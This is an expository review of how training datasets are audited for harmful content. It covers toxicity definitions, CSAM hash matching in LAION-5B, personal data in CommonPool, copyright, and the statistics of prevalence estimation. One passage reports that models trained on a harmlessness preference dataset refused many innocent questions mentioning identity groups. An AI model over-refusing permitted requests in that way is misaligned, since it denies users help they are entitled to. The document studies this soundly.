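The distinction between topical and toxic pages changes which dataset looks worse. An auditor who counted every page about a harmful subject would find about 7.5 per cent in Common Crawl and 14.5 per cent in FineWeb, and would conclude that FineWeb was nearly twice as bad. An auditor who counted only toxic pages would find FineWeb slightly better. Mendu and colleagues explain that quality filters remove many shopping pages and keep more pages on news, health and law, which often discuss harm without promoting it.

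These percentages are raw counts of labels, uncorrected for the prompt's errors. The prompt's weakest results include those for hate and violence, where it missed 39 per cent of the toxic pages. The main source of confusion was pages that report someone's hateful remark or act. HarmFormer had similar trouble. Its scores measure agreement with the prompt rather than accuracy in detecting harm, because the labels in its test came from the prompt. Its high overall score therefore shows that it imitates the prompt well, including some of the prompt's mistakes.

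An audit's results also depend on which model applies the written definition. When Mendu and colleagues gave the same prompt to other models, recall for toxic pages fell from 0.79 with GPT-4o to 0.55 with Gemini 2 Flash, 0.23 with Gemma 2 and 0.03 with a version of DeepSeek's R1. They had expected worse results from the other models because they had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o. As with the definitions of extremism, an auditor who publishes the wording but not the model leaves out much of what determines the count.

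Some of the judgements are also open to dispute. The example of toxic ideological content is a Reddit thread whose title begins with a crude question about conservatives, and another auditor might consider it merely rude. Mendu and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't cover culture-specific sensitivities. Their example is a page recommending head massages, which could offend people who regard the head as sacred.

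A more basic limitation is that an author's intent does not determine what a model will do with the text. The wartime pamphlet is toxic by this standard, but the developer of a hate-speech detector needs it. A careful clinical page about eating disorders is topical, but its content does not belong in a children's story. Mendu and colleagues did not test whether removing the toxic pages from the training data improves a model's behaviour, and list this as future work.

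### What a definition has to state

A more careful definition would at least state its assumptions. In *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), Rauh, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind proposed six things that anyone testing a language model for harm should make explicit. They wrote the list for testing what models produce and did not consider how to describe training datasets, though they thought someone might adapt it for other purposes.

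The first item is the harm itself, the real effect on people that the measurement is supposed to approximate. The second is whether the harm is representational, allocative or a matter of capability, as when a model answers questions about one group less accurately. The third is whether a single text can be harmful or only a pattern across many texts. The sentence "He was a doctor" harms no one, but a model that nearly always makes doctors male may harm people. The fourth is context, which includes the surrounding text, the application and the society. The fifth is who is harmed: the people the text describes, its readers, the person who appears to have written it, or society at large. The last is which demographic groups the test covers and how it identifies them.

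An auditor looking for hate speech against Muslims in English web text could fill in the list like this.

| What to state | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| The harm | A model repeats or endorses calls for violence against Muslims or descriptions of them as less than human. Criticism of religious doctrine does not count. |
| Type | Representational |
| Single text or pattern | A single page can qualify |
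| Context | Text: the whole page. Society: the English-speaking web. Application: unknown. |
| Who suffers it | Muslims, as the people described, whether or not they use the model |
| Groups | Muslims and people whom attackers take for Muslims, including references in code |

The auditor can choose most of the items on the list, but not the application. Rauh and colleagues say that harmful output is hard to characterise without an application in mind, and recommend stating where a test is relevant and where it isn't. For a dataset, the auditor could do this by attaching a condition to a finding, such as "harmful if the model will talk to the public without supervision". A developer building a hate-speech detector would then know that the finding doesn't apply.

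An auditor who defined harm as a pattern across pages might instead measure how often the word "Muslim" appears near words about terrorism. Accurate news reports would then contribute to the harm, although each is unobjectionable by itself, and deleting the hateful pages might barely change the result. Both audits described above look for single harmful pages, but Rauh and colleagues found that 13 of the 17 model tests they reviewed look for patterns. A dataset could therefore do well in an audit of its pages and still produce a model that fails most of these tests.

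The list also helps detect borrowed definitions that don't fit. The Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition suits moderating comments on a news site, where the reader is the person at risk. But a page in a training dataset isn't part of a discussion that someone could leave, and the people it insults may never read it. Many researchers still use the classifier to test language models, and Rauh and colleagues note that these researchers cannot change its definition.

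### Unlike harms under one label

Some researchers object to putting different harms under a single label. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers use to adjust a language model's behaviour after pretraining. Each entry is a conversation with two possible replies and a record of which one a crowdworker preferred. For the "harmless" part, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies but deliberately did not define harm, to get more varied examples.

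The subjects of the crowdworkers' attempts included racist language, theft, privacy, drugs and harmful pranks. The dataset gives equal weight to a question about what the model would write in alphabet soup and to questions about violent crimes. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 conversations that crowdworkers had chosen as the more harmless of a pair. The model refused appropriately or explained the problem in only 11.8 per cent of them. In 44.5 per cent, it was harmless only because it had failed, for example by replying with nonsense. The remaining 43.7 per cent were harmful, but less so than the alternative.

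They then trained three older models on the dataset and tested them with dangerous and innocent questions. One of them, GPT-2, refused 92 per cent of innocent questions that mentioned African Americans, but only 20 per cent of those that mentioned older people. When Chehbouni and colleagues removed every conversation whose prompt contained a term for an identity group, two of the three models refused fewer innocent questions overall. They argue that the models had learned to associate some groups with harm, because terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the "harmless" part of the dataset than in the "helpful" part.

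This is good evidence that a vague label can hurt the people it is meant to protect, but weaker evidence against bundling harms together, because the experiment did not include a dataset that kept them separate and poor replies may explain some of the refusals. Chehbouni and colleagues also caution that preference datasets differ fundamentally from web text, since people put harmful replies in them on purpose.

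Mendu and colleagues provide more direct evidence from pretraining data that totals can hide differences between harms. Common Crawl and FineWeb have almost the same share of toxic pages (4.1 and 3.9 per cent), but FineWeb has less than half as much toxic sexual content and nearly twice as much content that promotes self-inflicted harm. An auditor who saw only the totals might think that FineWeb's filters had achieved nothing. Similarly, HarmFormer's precision is 0.88 overall but only 0.59 for hate and violence. Auditors can avoid this problem by defining, counting and reporting each harm separately, which takes little extra work once they have the labels.

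### Harm that depends on the conversation

Separate definitions would not satisfy a critic who thinks nobody can define harm in advance. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) takes this position on AI systems that adapt to each user. Cha argues that most audits assume that auditors can specify harm outside real interactions, that members of a demographic group agree on what is harmful, and that harm doesn't change over time.

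All three can fail. For example, a user may enjoy recommendations for food from their own culture and later see them as stereotyping, while another member of the same group may have disliked them from the start. Neither reaction is a property of the recommendation, so an auditor who studied only the recommendation would find nothing wrong. Cha proposes that users should be able to flag harm as it happens, explain it if they wish, and adopt or reject descriptions written by others.

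The paper is about finished systems and doesn't discuss pretraining data, but its argument would apply even more strongly there. If an auditor can't identify harm from a model's reply, a web page in the model's training data is even less informative. Cha supports this conceptual argument with psychological studies of how people perceive bias, but did not test how much harm ordinary audits miss.

Its scope is also limited. Cha concentrates on harms that users notice and report, and sets aside slurs, explicit stereotypes and plainly abusive content because people broadly agree that these are harmful. An auditor can still search a dataset for such material. Many of the people at risk will also never talk to the model. For example, someone whom a model describes to a stranger as a criminal cannot flag the reply.

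Cha recognises that relying on users would place a heavier burden on people whose views differ from a system's defaults, often members of marginalised groups. They would have to correct the system more often and reveal more about themselves in the process. Sharing descriptions of harm within a community is meant to reduce this burden. But the reports would still come after pretraining, when the developer has already chosen the data. They could improve the specification for the next dataset but not replace it.

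### The definitions inside filters

Developers cannot put off this choice until people use the model, because every harm filter already contains a definition of harm. In C4, the definition was the word list. Other developers use classifiers, which define harm through their training examples and the score at which they reject a page. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and papers and identified eight strategies for filtering out harmful content. Filters' decisions often conflict with human judgement. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), annotators who considered the harm of both keeping and removing a sentence would have kept 88.5 per cent of the content that filters flagged.

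Even light filtering involves a choice about which harms count. Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's training data because some uses might need it, but excluded certain sites known to contain a lot of personal information about private individuals. It treated privacy loss as a reason to remove data however the model would be used, but left toxicity to be addressed later.

These definitions aren't necessarily right, but they weaken the case for going without one, because auditors who don't write down a definition usually rely on an unwritten one. Other people can object to a written definition and point out whose experience it leaves out. Kirk and colleagues argue that people who often face abuse and hate speech should shape the understanding of harm, and cite research in which annotators with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic. In the two audits of web text described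 here, two specialists at Microsoft and one academic set the standard through their own reading of the text.

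## Harms that do not depend on how the data are used

Photographs of child sexual abuse are the clearest case of harm that does not depend on how the data are used. Each new copy wrongs the child again, and possessing one is a crime in many countries, so an auditor can call such a photograph harmful without knowing what task the data will be used for.

Personal data and copyrighted works can also cause use-independent harm, although a different party decides in each case what counts as harm.

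| Item | Who defines the harm | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal abuse imagery | The law, as applied by child-protection analysts | Match against a list of known images |
| Personal data | The person concerned, with some backing from privacy law | Software that looks for names, faces and documents, then a check by hand |
| Copyrighted work | The rights holder, subject to exceptions in law | Records of ownership and licences |

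Prevalence matters much less for these harms than for stereotypes or toxic language, because even one illegal image in a dataset of five billion is a reason to act.

### Matching against lists of known images

Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short codes computed from image and video files. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of online child abuse, maintains one of the largest. Its analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and by the end of 2025 it was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. An auditor with access to such a list can search a dataset without looking at any pictures or defining harm. Auditors who use the same list and matching method will get the same count, unlike in the audits for extremism and toxicity.

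The matching method matters because there are two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters the file at all, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, changes only slightly when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Software treats pictures *x* and *y* as a match if the distance between their hashes is no greater than a threshold *t*:

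*d*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*y*)) ≤ *t*

Raising *t* catches more altered copies of known images, but it also catches more unrelated pictures.

### The audit of LAION-5B

The best-known search of this kind is Thiel (2023), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, where CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined LAION-5B because developers had used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The study used both kinds of hash, as well as classifiers and a search for pictures similar to those already found, which turned up new candidates that outside organisations later verified.

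The researchers did not view the abuse images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they reported matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could. The images came from sources including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images, 1,008 of them confirmed by outside organisations. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) says the team examined more than 32 million entries and thought its count was probably "a significant undercount".

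LAION-5B contains links and captions, so anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites. In its first response, LAION stressed that it distributed no images and had filtered the links before release. This reasonably distinguishes LAION from the people who used its dataset, but it doesn't help those users. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset "for whatever purpose" had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid them. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford team advised people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or get help cleaning them.

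LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. It obtained 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, and more from Thiel (LAION, 2024). It compared these with hashes it had computed for its own entries in early 2023, and removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million. Many of those links were probably dead by then.

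LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to abuse material known to its partners. The dataset could contain more illegal images than that. At least 1,089 of the matches, nearly half, were missing from the two charities' lists and came only from hashes Thiel supplied after searching the dataset by several methods. LAION also used only cryptographic hashes, which would miss a resized copy of a listed image.

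In addition to using the lists, LAION removed about 65 million entries that combined suspicious keywords with a score above 0.95 from a classifier for unsafe pictures. A stricter version of the dataset omits 176 million. These larger cuts made it safer to clean old copies, because a user can delete every entry missing from the new version without learning which few of those tens of millions contain illegal links.

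Removing the matched links, one in every 2.6 million, does almost nothing to reduce use-dependent harm because it can't noticeably change which countries the pictures come from or how the captions describe women.

Withdrawing a dataset also doesn't remove the copies people already have. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of faces that included private individuals who had not consented. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, report that less than two months later someone uploaded it to the file-sharing site Academic Torrents, and that researchers have since used its data in hundreds of published papers. Microsoft had told the Financial Times only that its "research challenge is over", which gave other researchers little reason to stop using the data.

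### Later searches by charities and companies

Academic Torrents also distributed NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that nearly 680 of these images were known or suspected to show the abuse or exploitation of minors. More than 120 showed victims the charity could identify or already knew of. The charity also found over 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it.

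NudeNet is a domain-specific dataset for content moderation, a task that might protect children, but the abuse images in it were still illegal. The Canadian Centre flagged about one image in 1,000. That share is far higher than in LAION-5B, but the two figures aren't comparable because NudeNet drew partly on pornography sites and the Centre combined matching with a review by hand. The Centre did not search for abuse images it didn't already know about.

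The largest search so far had the opposite problem, too many matches. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of public items that it had gathered for training and reported 1,098,047 of them to NCMEC as possible abuse material. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, The Star, 2026). In April 2026, Amazon (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that its staff had reviewed the matches and that only 4,376 were abuse material. The other 99.6 per cent were false matches, and Amazon retracted those reports.

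Amazon scanned billions of items and wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand, a low error rate by ordinary standards. But abuse images were so much rarer than these errors that nearly every match was wrong. Any auditor who searches a web-scale dataset for something rare will have the same problem, and will need either a stricter threshold or a lot of checking by hand.

Amazon removed the flagged items before training, so no model learned from them. Its reports to NCMEC did not include where the files came from, so NCMEC could not ask the websites to take them down, which could have helped the children in the pictures. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that nothing could be done with the reports. Amazon later supplied web addresses, where it had them, for the confirmed images.

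The reports also misled the public. NCMEC's form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies tick for several reasons. Amazon filed 380,000 reports in early 2025, none of which, according to the company, concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how journalists took these reports as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and how a press release for a Senate bill repeated the mistake.

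Other companies have published much less. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported possible abuse material in training data. Meta said it searches but would not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it searches but had reported none. Bloomberg's source at NCMEC described the other companies' reports as "a handful". But an NCMEC breakdown for 2025 lists more than 12,000 reports, excluding Amazon's, of abuse material that companies said they had found in training data. Nobody can tell from these figures whose data were cleanest without knowing how much each company scanned and at what threshold.

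A list cannot include images that analysts have not yet seen, and the supply of new images is growing. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* records 8,029 realistic AI-generated criminal images and videos in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the IWF found more AI-generated abuse images than in all of 2025. A classifier can flag an unlisted picture by its content, and OpenAI (2026) published documentation for one in November. But classifying pictures by content brings back the disagreements about definition and the errors that matching to a vetted list avoids.

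The definition also depends on the country. British law, for example, deals with drawings and cartoons of child abuse under a different statute from photographs. An auditor therefore has to state a list's date and which country's law it reflects.

### Personal data in CommonPool

People are often the only ones who can say whether a use of their personal data is acceptable. A jobseeker who posts a CV wants employers to read it but may object to a company training an image generator on it. Privacy scholars use the term contextual integrity for the principle that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it.

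Scholars argue that gathering scattered public facts in one place does harm at the moment of collection, because it destroys the practical obscurity the facts had when few people would ever find them. They are replying to the usual defence of web scraping, which is that the information was already public. Their argument is stronger for a home address on an old CV than for a politician's name, which is public in any setting.

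Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined how much of this material is in DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion links to captioned images. Users had downloaded the dataset over 2 million times. In April 2025 the team downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1 per cent. More than a fifth of the image links no longer worked.

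Researchers searched the captions, and the text that software could read inside the images, for personal information, then inspected the flagged items by hand. They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, some of them children's. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and condition.

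For CVs and cover letters, Hong and colleagues made an estimate for the whole dataset. A keyword search produced 3,634 images that they could download. They discarded those that were illegible, fake or not CVs, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and counted only the 168 CVs that shared at least three details, such as a job title, city or graduation year, with a LinkedIn profile or similar page.

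The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so the best estimate for the whole is 168,000 CVs. The random error in a count of rare items is roughly the square root of the count, or about 13 for the 168 in the sample. An ordinary 95 per cent interval for the whole dataset would therefore run from about 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues reported a wider interval, from 136,000 to 200,000, because they were making several estimates at once. They treat the lower figure as a minimum because a keyword search misses some CVs and some real people have no public profile.

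Many of the CVs contained more than a work history. Some disclosed a disability, a criminal record, or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Others gave contact details for referees, who may not have known that the CV was online.

### Why blurring and redaction missed cases

CommonPool's creators tried to protect people by running a face detector, SCRFD, over the images and saving the position of each face it found, so that the download script could blur the faces. In their own test, SCRFD found about 91 per cent of faces.

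Hong and colleagues checked the result with a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition found a face and SCRFD found none. They inspected these images by hand and found real human faces in 854; the rest were drawings or errors. Scaled to 12.8 billion images, that rate gives about 109 million with unblurred faces (interval 100 million to 119 million). The true figure is probably higher because the method can't count faces that both detectors missed.

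Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels in area, and on average they were darker than the faces SCRFD detected. Many would be hard to recognise, but 52 of the 854 images also came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Blurring also leaves the caption intact, and it is optional. A user who turns it off can use the saved positions to cut out every face the detector found.

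Automatic redaction of text has different weaknesses. Hong and colleagues used Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal information, to flag items for inspection. It wrongly flagged random strings of digits as identity or account numbers, and such tools also miss private details that follow no fixed pattern. Filtering only captions would also miss text inside images, such as a photographed CV. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images, though many of these were false alarms.

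Better redaction may not fully solve the problem either. Hong and colleagues cite research in which removing some personal information led models to memorise more of what remained. Redaction can therefore reduce harm that does not depend on how the data are used while increasing harm that does.

### Consent and the law

No detector can determine whether someone agreed to be in a dataset. One image in the sample came from a news article about a high school student at a queer event. The student had given the newspaper an interview and the photograph, which is good evidence that they agreed to appear in the article but no evidence that they agreed to AI training. Many identity documents were on image-hosting sites, where Hong and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the owner or a thief had posted them. They traced one military document with a social security number to an account in the person's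 own name. A copy was also on another site, so deleting the original post would not have removed the copy.

Letting people opt out puts the work of getting data removed on those who know least about the dataset. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. But during LAION's later safety review, Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links that might expose children's private information, and LAION removed every match even though it could confirm only some of them.

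Privacy law defines protected information in a way that doesn't depend on finding each person, but the definition varies by place. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it is already public. California's law exempts information that people have lawfully made public themselves or that has appeared in widely distributed media. Oregon has a similar exemption but requires consent for sensitive data, which includes data about a known child under 13. A CV that someone has posted publicly could therefore be protected in Germany but exempt in California.

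Whether the law applies also depends on who holds the data, though a person pictured in it has the same reason to object either way. California's privacy law applies only to businesses above a certain size, so Hong and colleagues think it probably did not cover the academics who compiled CommonPool, but it would cover a large technology company that trained a model on the dataset.

### Copyright

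A rights holder can choose whether to object to the copying of a copyrighted work, but whether the objection succeeds depends on the law. The rights holder is often not the person whose privacy is at stake. For example, a photographer normally owns the copyright in a portrait, but the privacy interest is the sitter's, so an auditor can't treat permission from one as permission from the other. MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset built from Flickr photographs, raised both problems. Luccioni and colleagues report that a newspaper investigation suggested it broke an Illinois law on biometric data, and that datasets drawn from Flickr may also breach the photographs' Creative Commons licences.

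A dataset's licence may not cover the works it includes or links to. CommonPool's licence permits commercial use, but it covers the table of links and captions, not the pictures. A licence notice beside a picture is also unreliable if the uploader didn't own the rights to the picture. An auditor could match a dataset against a catalogue of books or songs, much as Amazon matched images, but a match would show only that the work is there, not whether the owner had licensed the copy or whether a legal exception allowed it.

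Because of those exceptions, copyright harm depends more on how the data are used than the other harms in this section do. In the United States, whether copying counts as fair use depends partly on the purpose of the copy. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* in 2025, a federal judge ruled that training a language model on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The harm in the second part of the ruling comes almost entirely from collecting and holding the books. The ruling came from one trial court, and courts elsewhere apply different exceptions.

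An auditor can get some further evidence from website owners' wishes, though these change over time. Many sites use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Common Crawl obeys these files, but CommonPool's links come from crawls made between 2014 and 2022, before many owners began to refuse AI crawlers. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample, 19 per cent of the failures occurred because the site denied permission. All of those images were available when CommonPool's creators built the dataset, so earlier users may still hold copies that the site would now refuse them.

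## Counting harmful content at web scale

Any large collection of web text will contain some hate speech, so an auditor usually wants to know how much, whereas a single illegal image is reason enough to act. Auditors usually estimate prevalence by running a detector over a random sample, checking some of the results by hand to correct the detector's rate, and applying the corrected rate to the whole dataset.

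Sampling is the easy part. If the detector flags a share *q* of *n* randomly chosen documents, an ordinary 95 per cent interval for the flagged share of the whole dataset extends on either side of *q* by about

1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *n*)

With a million documents and a flagged share of 1 per cent, the margin of error is 0.02 percentage points. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the formula treats documents as independent, but pages from one website often share authors and templates. The formula also leaves out the detector's mistakes, which usually matter far more.

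### What detectors can recognise

A word list is the simplest detector. It finds slurs and explicit terms wherever they occur, including in court reports, novels and essays by people the slurs target, but it misses contempt expressed in ordinary words. A list of web addresses is cruder still, because it classifies a whole site without any check of its text. *GlotCC* (2024), which describes a web corpus for minority languages, labels pages using a blocklist that classes 3.5 million domains as adult. It leaves users to decide whether to remove the flagged pages, mainly because the list includes some harmless sites.

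A classifier can detect an abusive sentence that contains no word from a blocklist, but it is reliable only for the kinds of abuse in its training examples. Many classifiers also process only the first few hundred words of a page.

A language model can act as a judge, as in the audits of extremist speech in Dolma and of topical and toxic web pages, where the count depended heavily on which model was used. A judge can consider context, and the auditor can change the written definition without training anything. But a judge can also miss most of what it is meant to find. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes one that monitored conversations with AI agents and had a recall of about 0.2. If a judge like that flags nothing, the auditor can't set an upper limit on the true rate without a separate check by people.

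### The arithmetic of rare categories

A detector's sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful documents it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless documents it does not flag. Suppose one document in a thousand is hate speech, and an auditor runs a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity over a million documents.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
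|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged documents, or 8 per cent, are hate speech. An auditor who treated the flagged share as the prevalence would report 1.09 per cent, about eleven times the true figure.

An auditor who knows the two error rates can correct for this. If *p* is the true prevalence, the flagged share is the sum of the harmful documents the detector catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

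*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and is standard in epidemiology. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that act as judges. In the example it recovers the right answer:

(0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

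But if the auditor believed that the specificity was 98.9 per cent, the numerator would become 0.01089 − 0.011, and the estimated prevalence would be about −0.01 per cent. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains, the estimate is negative whenever the flagged share is smaller than the assumed rate of false positives. An error of the same size in the other direction, to 99.1 per cent, would double the estimate to 0.21 per cent.

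Measuring a specificity of 99 per cent to within a tenth of a percentage point requires reading about 38,000 harmless documents. Hand checks are usually much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which studied how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, estimated its judge's specificity at 96.8 per cent from 94 cases, of which the judge got 91 right. The study accounted for the uncertainty in this estimate by repeating the correction 10,000 times with error rates drawn at random from the range that the hand check allowed. Any audit that uses the correction should do something similar.

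The correction works well for common categories. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports a search for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The detector's specificity was only 94.2 per cent, but its missed flaws and false alarms almost cancelled out, so it flagged 26.1 per cent of the add-ons and the corrected figure was 26.5 per cent. At a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, the same detector would produce about 70 false alarms for every real flaw it found.

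*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found both situations in online discussions about AI. In polarised communities, where about a quarter of posts were toxic, the detector missed 22 toxic posts and wrongly flagged 25 others, so its total was nearly right. In general AI communities, it flagged 3.1 per cent of posts, while human readers marked 1.8 per cent as toxic.

The correction also fails when a detector misses nearly all harmful content, because its denominator approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result then becomes unstable. One model that Mendu and colleagues tried as a judge of web pages had a recall of 0.03. If its specificity were 0.98, the correction would multiply any error in the flagged share by 100.

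### Reading the flagged documents

For rare categories, it is better to read a sample of the flagged documents. In the example, a random 500 of the 10,890 would contain about 41 real cases of hate speech. From that sample, the auditor could estimate that about 640 to 1,160 of all the flagged documents were hate speech, without knowing the specificity. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a related method to count pregnancies mentioned in police reports of car crashes. It applies the correction only within a preselected group of reports, where such mentions are about a thousand times more common than in the whole collection.

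This still leaves the harmful documents that the detector missed. In the example, the 989,110 unflagged documents include 100 harmful ones, so someone would have to read almost 10,000 to expect to find one. Auditors therefore tend to measure sensitivity on a collection of known harmful documents, which may be easier to detect than those in the dataset. A prevalence based only on checking flagged documents is best reported as a minimum.

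*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes a method that avoids estimating the two error rates separately. It starts with the harmful share of a random sample labelled by people, then adjusts that share according to how much the detector's flagged share differs between the labelled sample and the full sample. But at a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, 1,000 labelled documents would contain only about one harmful document, far too few to be useful.

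### Detectors built for comments

A detector's error rates can also change when it is used on a different kind of text. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) lists the training data of five toxicity classifiers, all of which learned from online comments on YouTube, Wikipedia's discussion pages or Civil Comments, a platform for news sites. Comments are short and usually have one author, while a web page can be many times longer and may quote abuse to condemn it, sell a violent video game, or include a comment thread.

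Mendu and colleagues tested the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier built for moderating comments, on their 491 hand-labelled web pages. It found 51 per cent of the toxic pages, compared with 79 per cent for their GPT-4o prompt. In a larger collection, HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, found only 29 per cent of the pages the prompt had labelled toxic. After they retrained it on web pages, it found 78 per cent.

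The length of web pages seems to explain little of the apparent loss of accuracy. The retrained HateBERT still processed only 512 tokens of each page, and doubling the limit for another classifier raised recall only from 0.79 to 0.81. Perspective did about as badly on a separate set of short texts, with a recall of 0.55. The range of harms probably matters more, since Mendu and colleagues counted pages that promote conspiracy theories, extreme diets or drug dealing, which detectors of abusive comments were not designed to find. Part of the apparent loss therefore comes from a difference in how harm is defined.

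Length can still cause false alarms. Mendu and colleagues split long pages into 500-character pieces to fit them into Perspective, then used the highest score for each page. If each piece of a harmless page had a 1 per cent chance of scoring above the threshold, and the errors were independent, a page of 20 pieces would have an 18 per cent chance of being flagged.

Even error rates measured on web pages may not apply to a random sample of them. Mendu and colleagues chose most of the pages in their hand-labelled set for their closeness to harmful subjects, so the set had up to 167 toxic pages. If no page was counted under two harms, the GPT-4o prompt's reported accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the non-toxic pages. The prompt labelled only 4.1 per cent of Common Crawl toxic, so correcting for that error rate would give a negative prevalence. The prompt probably makes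 fewer mistakes on ordinary pages, such as those of online shops, than on borderline ones. Correcting the 4.1 per cent would require measuring the errors on a random sample.

### Hate speech and sexual content in Common Crawl

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) did one of the first audits of Common Crawl itself. They took a random 1 per cent of the files in the November and December 2020 crawl, which had 2.6 billion pages. Filtering by language left 5,835,339 pages, or about 115 gigabytes of text.

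They looked for hate speech with three detectors. The simplest was a list of hateful words and phrases from Hatebase, an online database. Because such lists produce many false positives, they counted a page only if it contained at least three entries. The second, HateSonar, is a classifier that uses word counts and was trained on text from web forums and Twitter. The third, DELIMIT, is a neural network trained on posts from Twitter and Reddit. For sexual content, they used only a list of terms from adult websites because they found no suitable classifier.

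They also tested a common quality filter, which scores each page by how well a language model trained on high-quality text such as Wikipedia predicts it. They split the pages into three equal groups by score. The table gives the percentage of pages that each detector flagged.

| Detector | All pages | Best-predicted third | Worst-predicted third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful terms, 1 or more | 17.78 | 18.95 | 17.19 |
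| Hateful terms, 3 or more | 6.38 | 6.19 | 8.26 |
| Hateful terms, 10 or more | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.70 |
| HateSonar | 4.02 | 3.47 | 5.09 |
| DELIMIT | 5.24 | 5.77 | 5.66 |
| Sexual terms, 1 or more | 2.36 | 1.81 | 3.97 |
| Sexual terms, 3 or more | 1.36 | 0.42 | 3.11 |
| Sexual terms, 10 or more | 0.73 | 0.08 | 1.98 |

The quality score separated out most of the heavily sexual pages but little of the hate speech. DELIMIT even flagged slightly more pages in the best-predicted third than in the worst-predicted.

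Luccioni and Viviano describe the three main figures for hate speech, 4.02, 5.24 and 6.38 per cent, as similar, but the detectors often flagged different pages. Among the pages Luccioni and Viviano read, the word list had picked up racial slurs, while HateSonar had also found debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that described violence against particular ethnic groups. The word list agreed more with HateSonar than with DELIMIT, probably because both rely on counting words.

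Similar totals from three detectors only weakly confirm each other if the detectors flagged different pages. Based on the totals alone, the share of pages flagged by at least one detector could be from 6.4 per cent, if the flagged sets overlapped as much as possible, to 15.6 per cent, if they did not overlap at all. Each detector found clear hate speech that the others missed, so using only one would have missed some of it.

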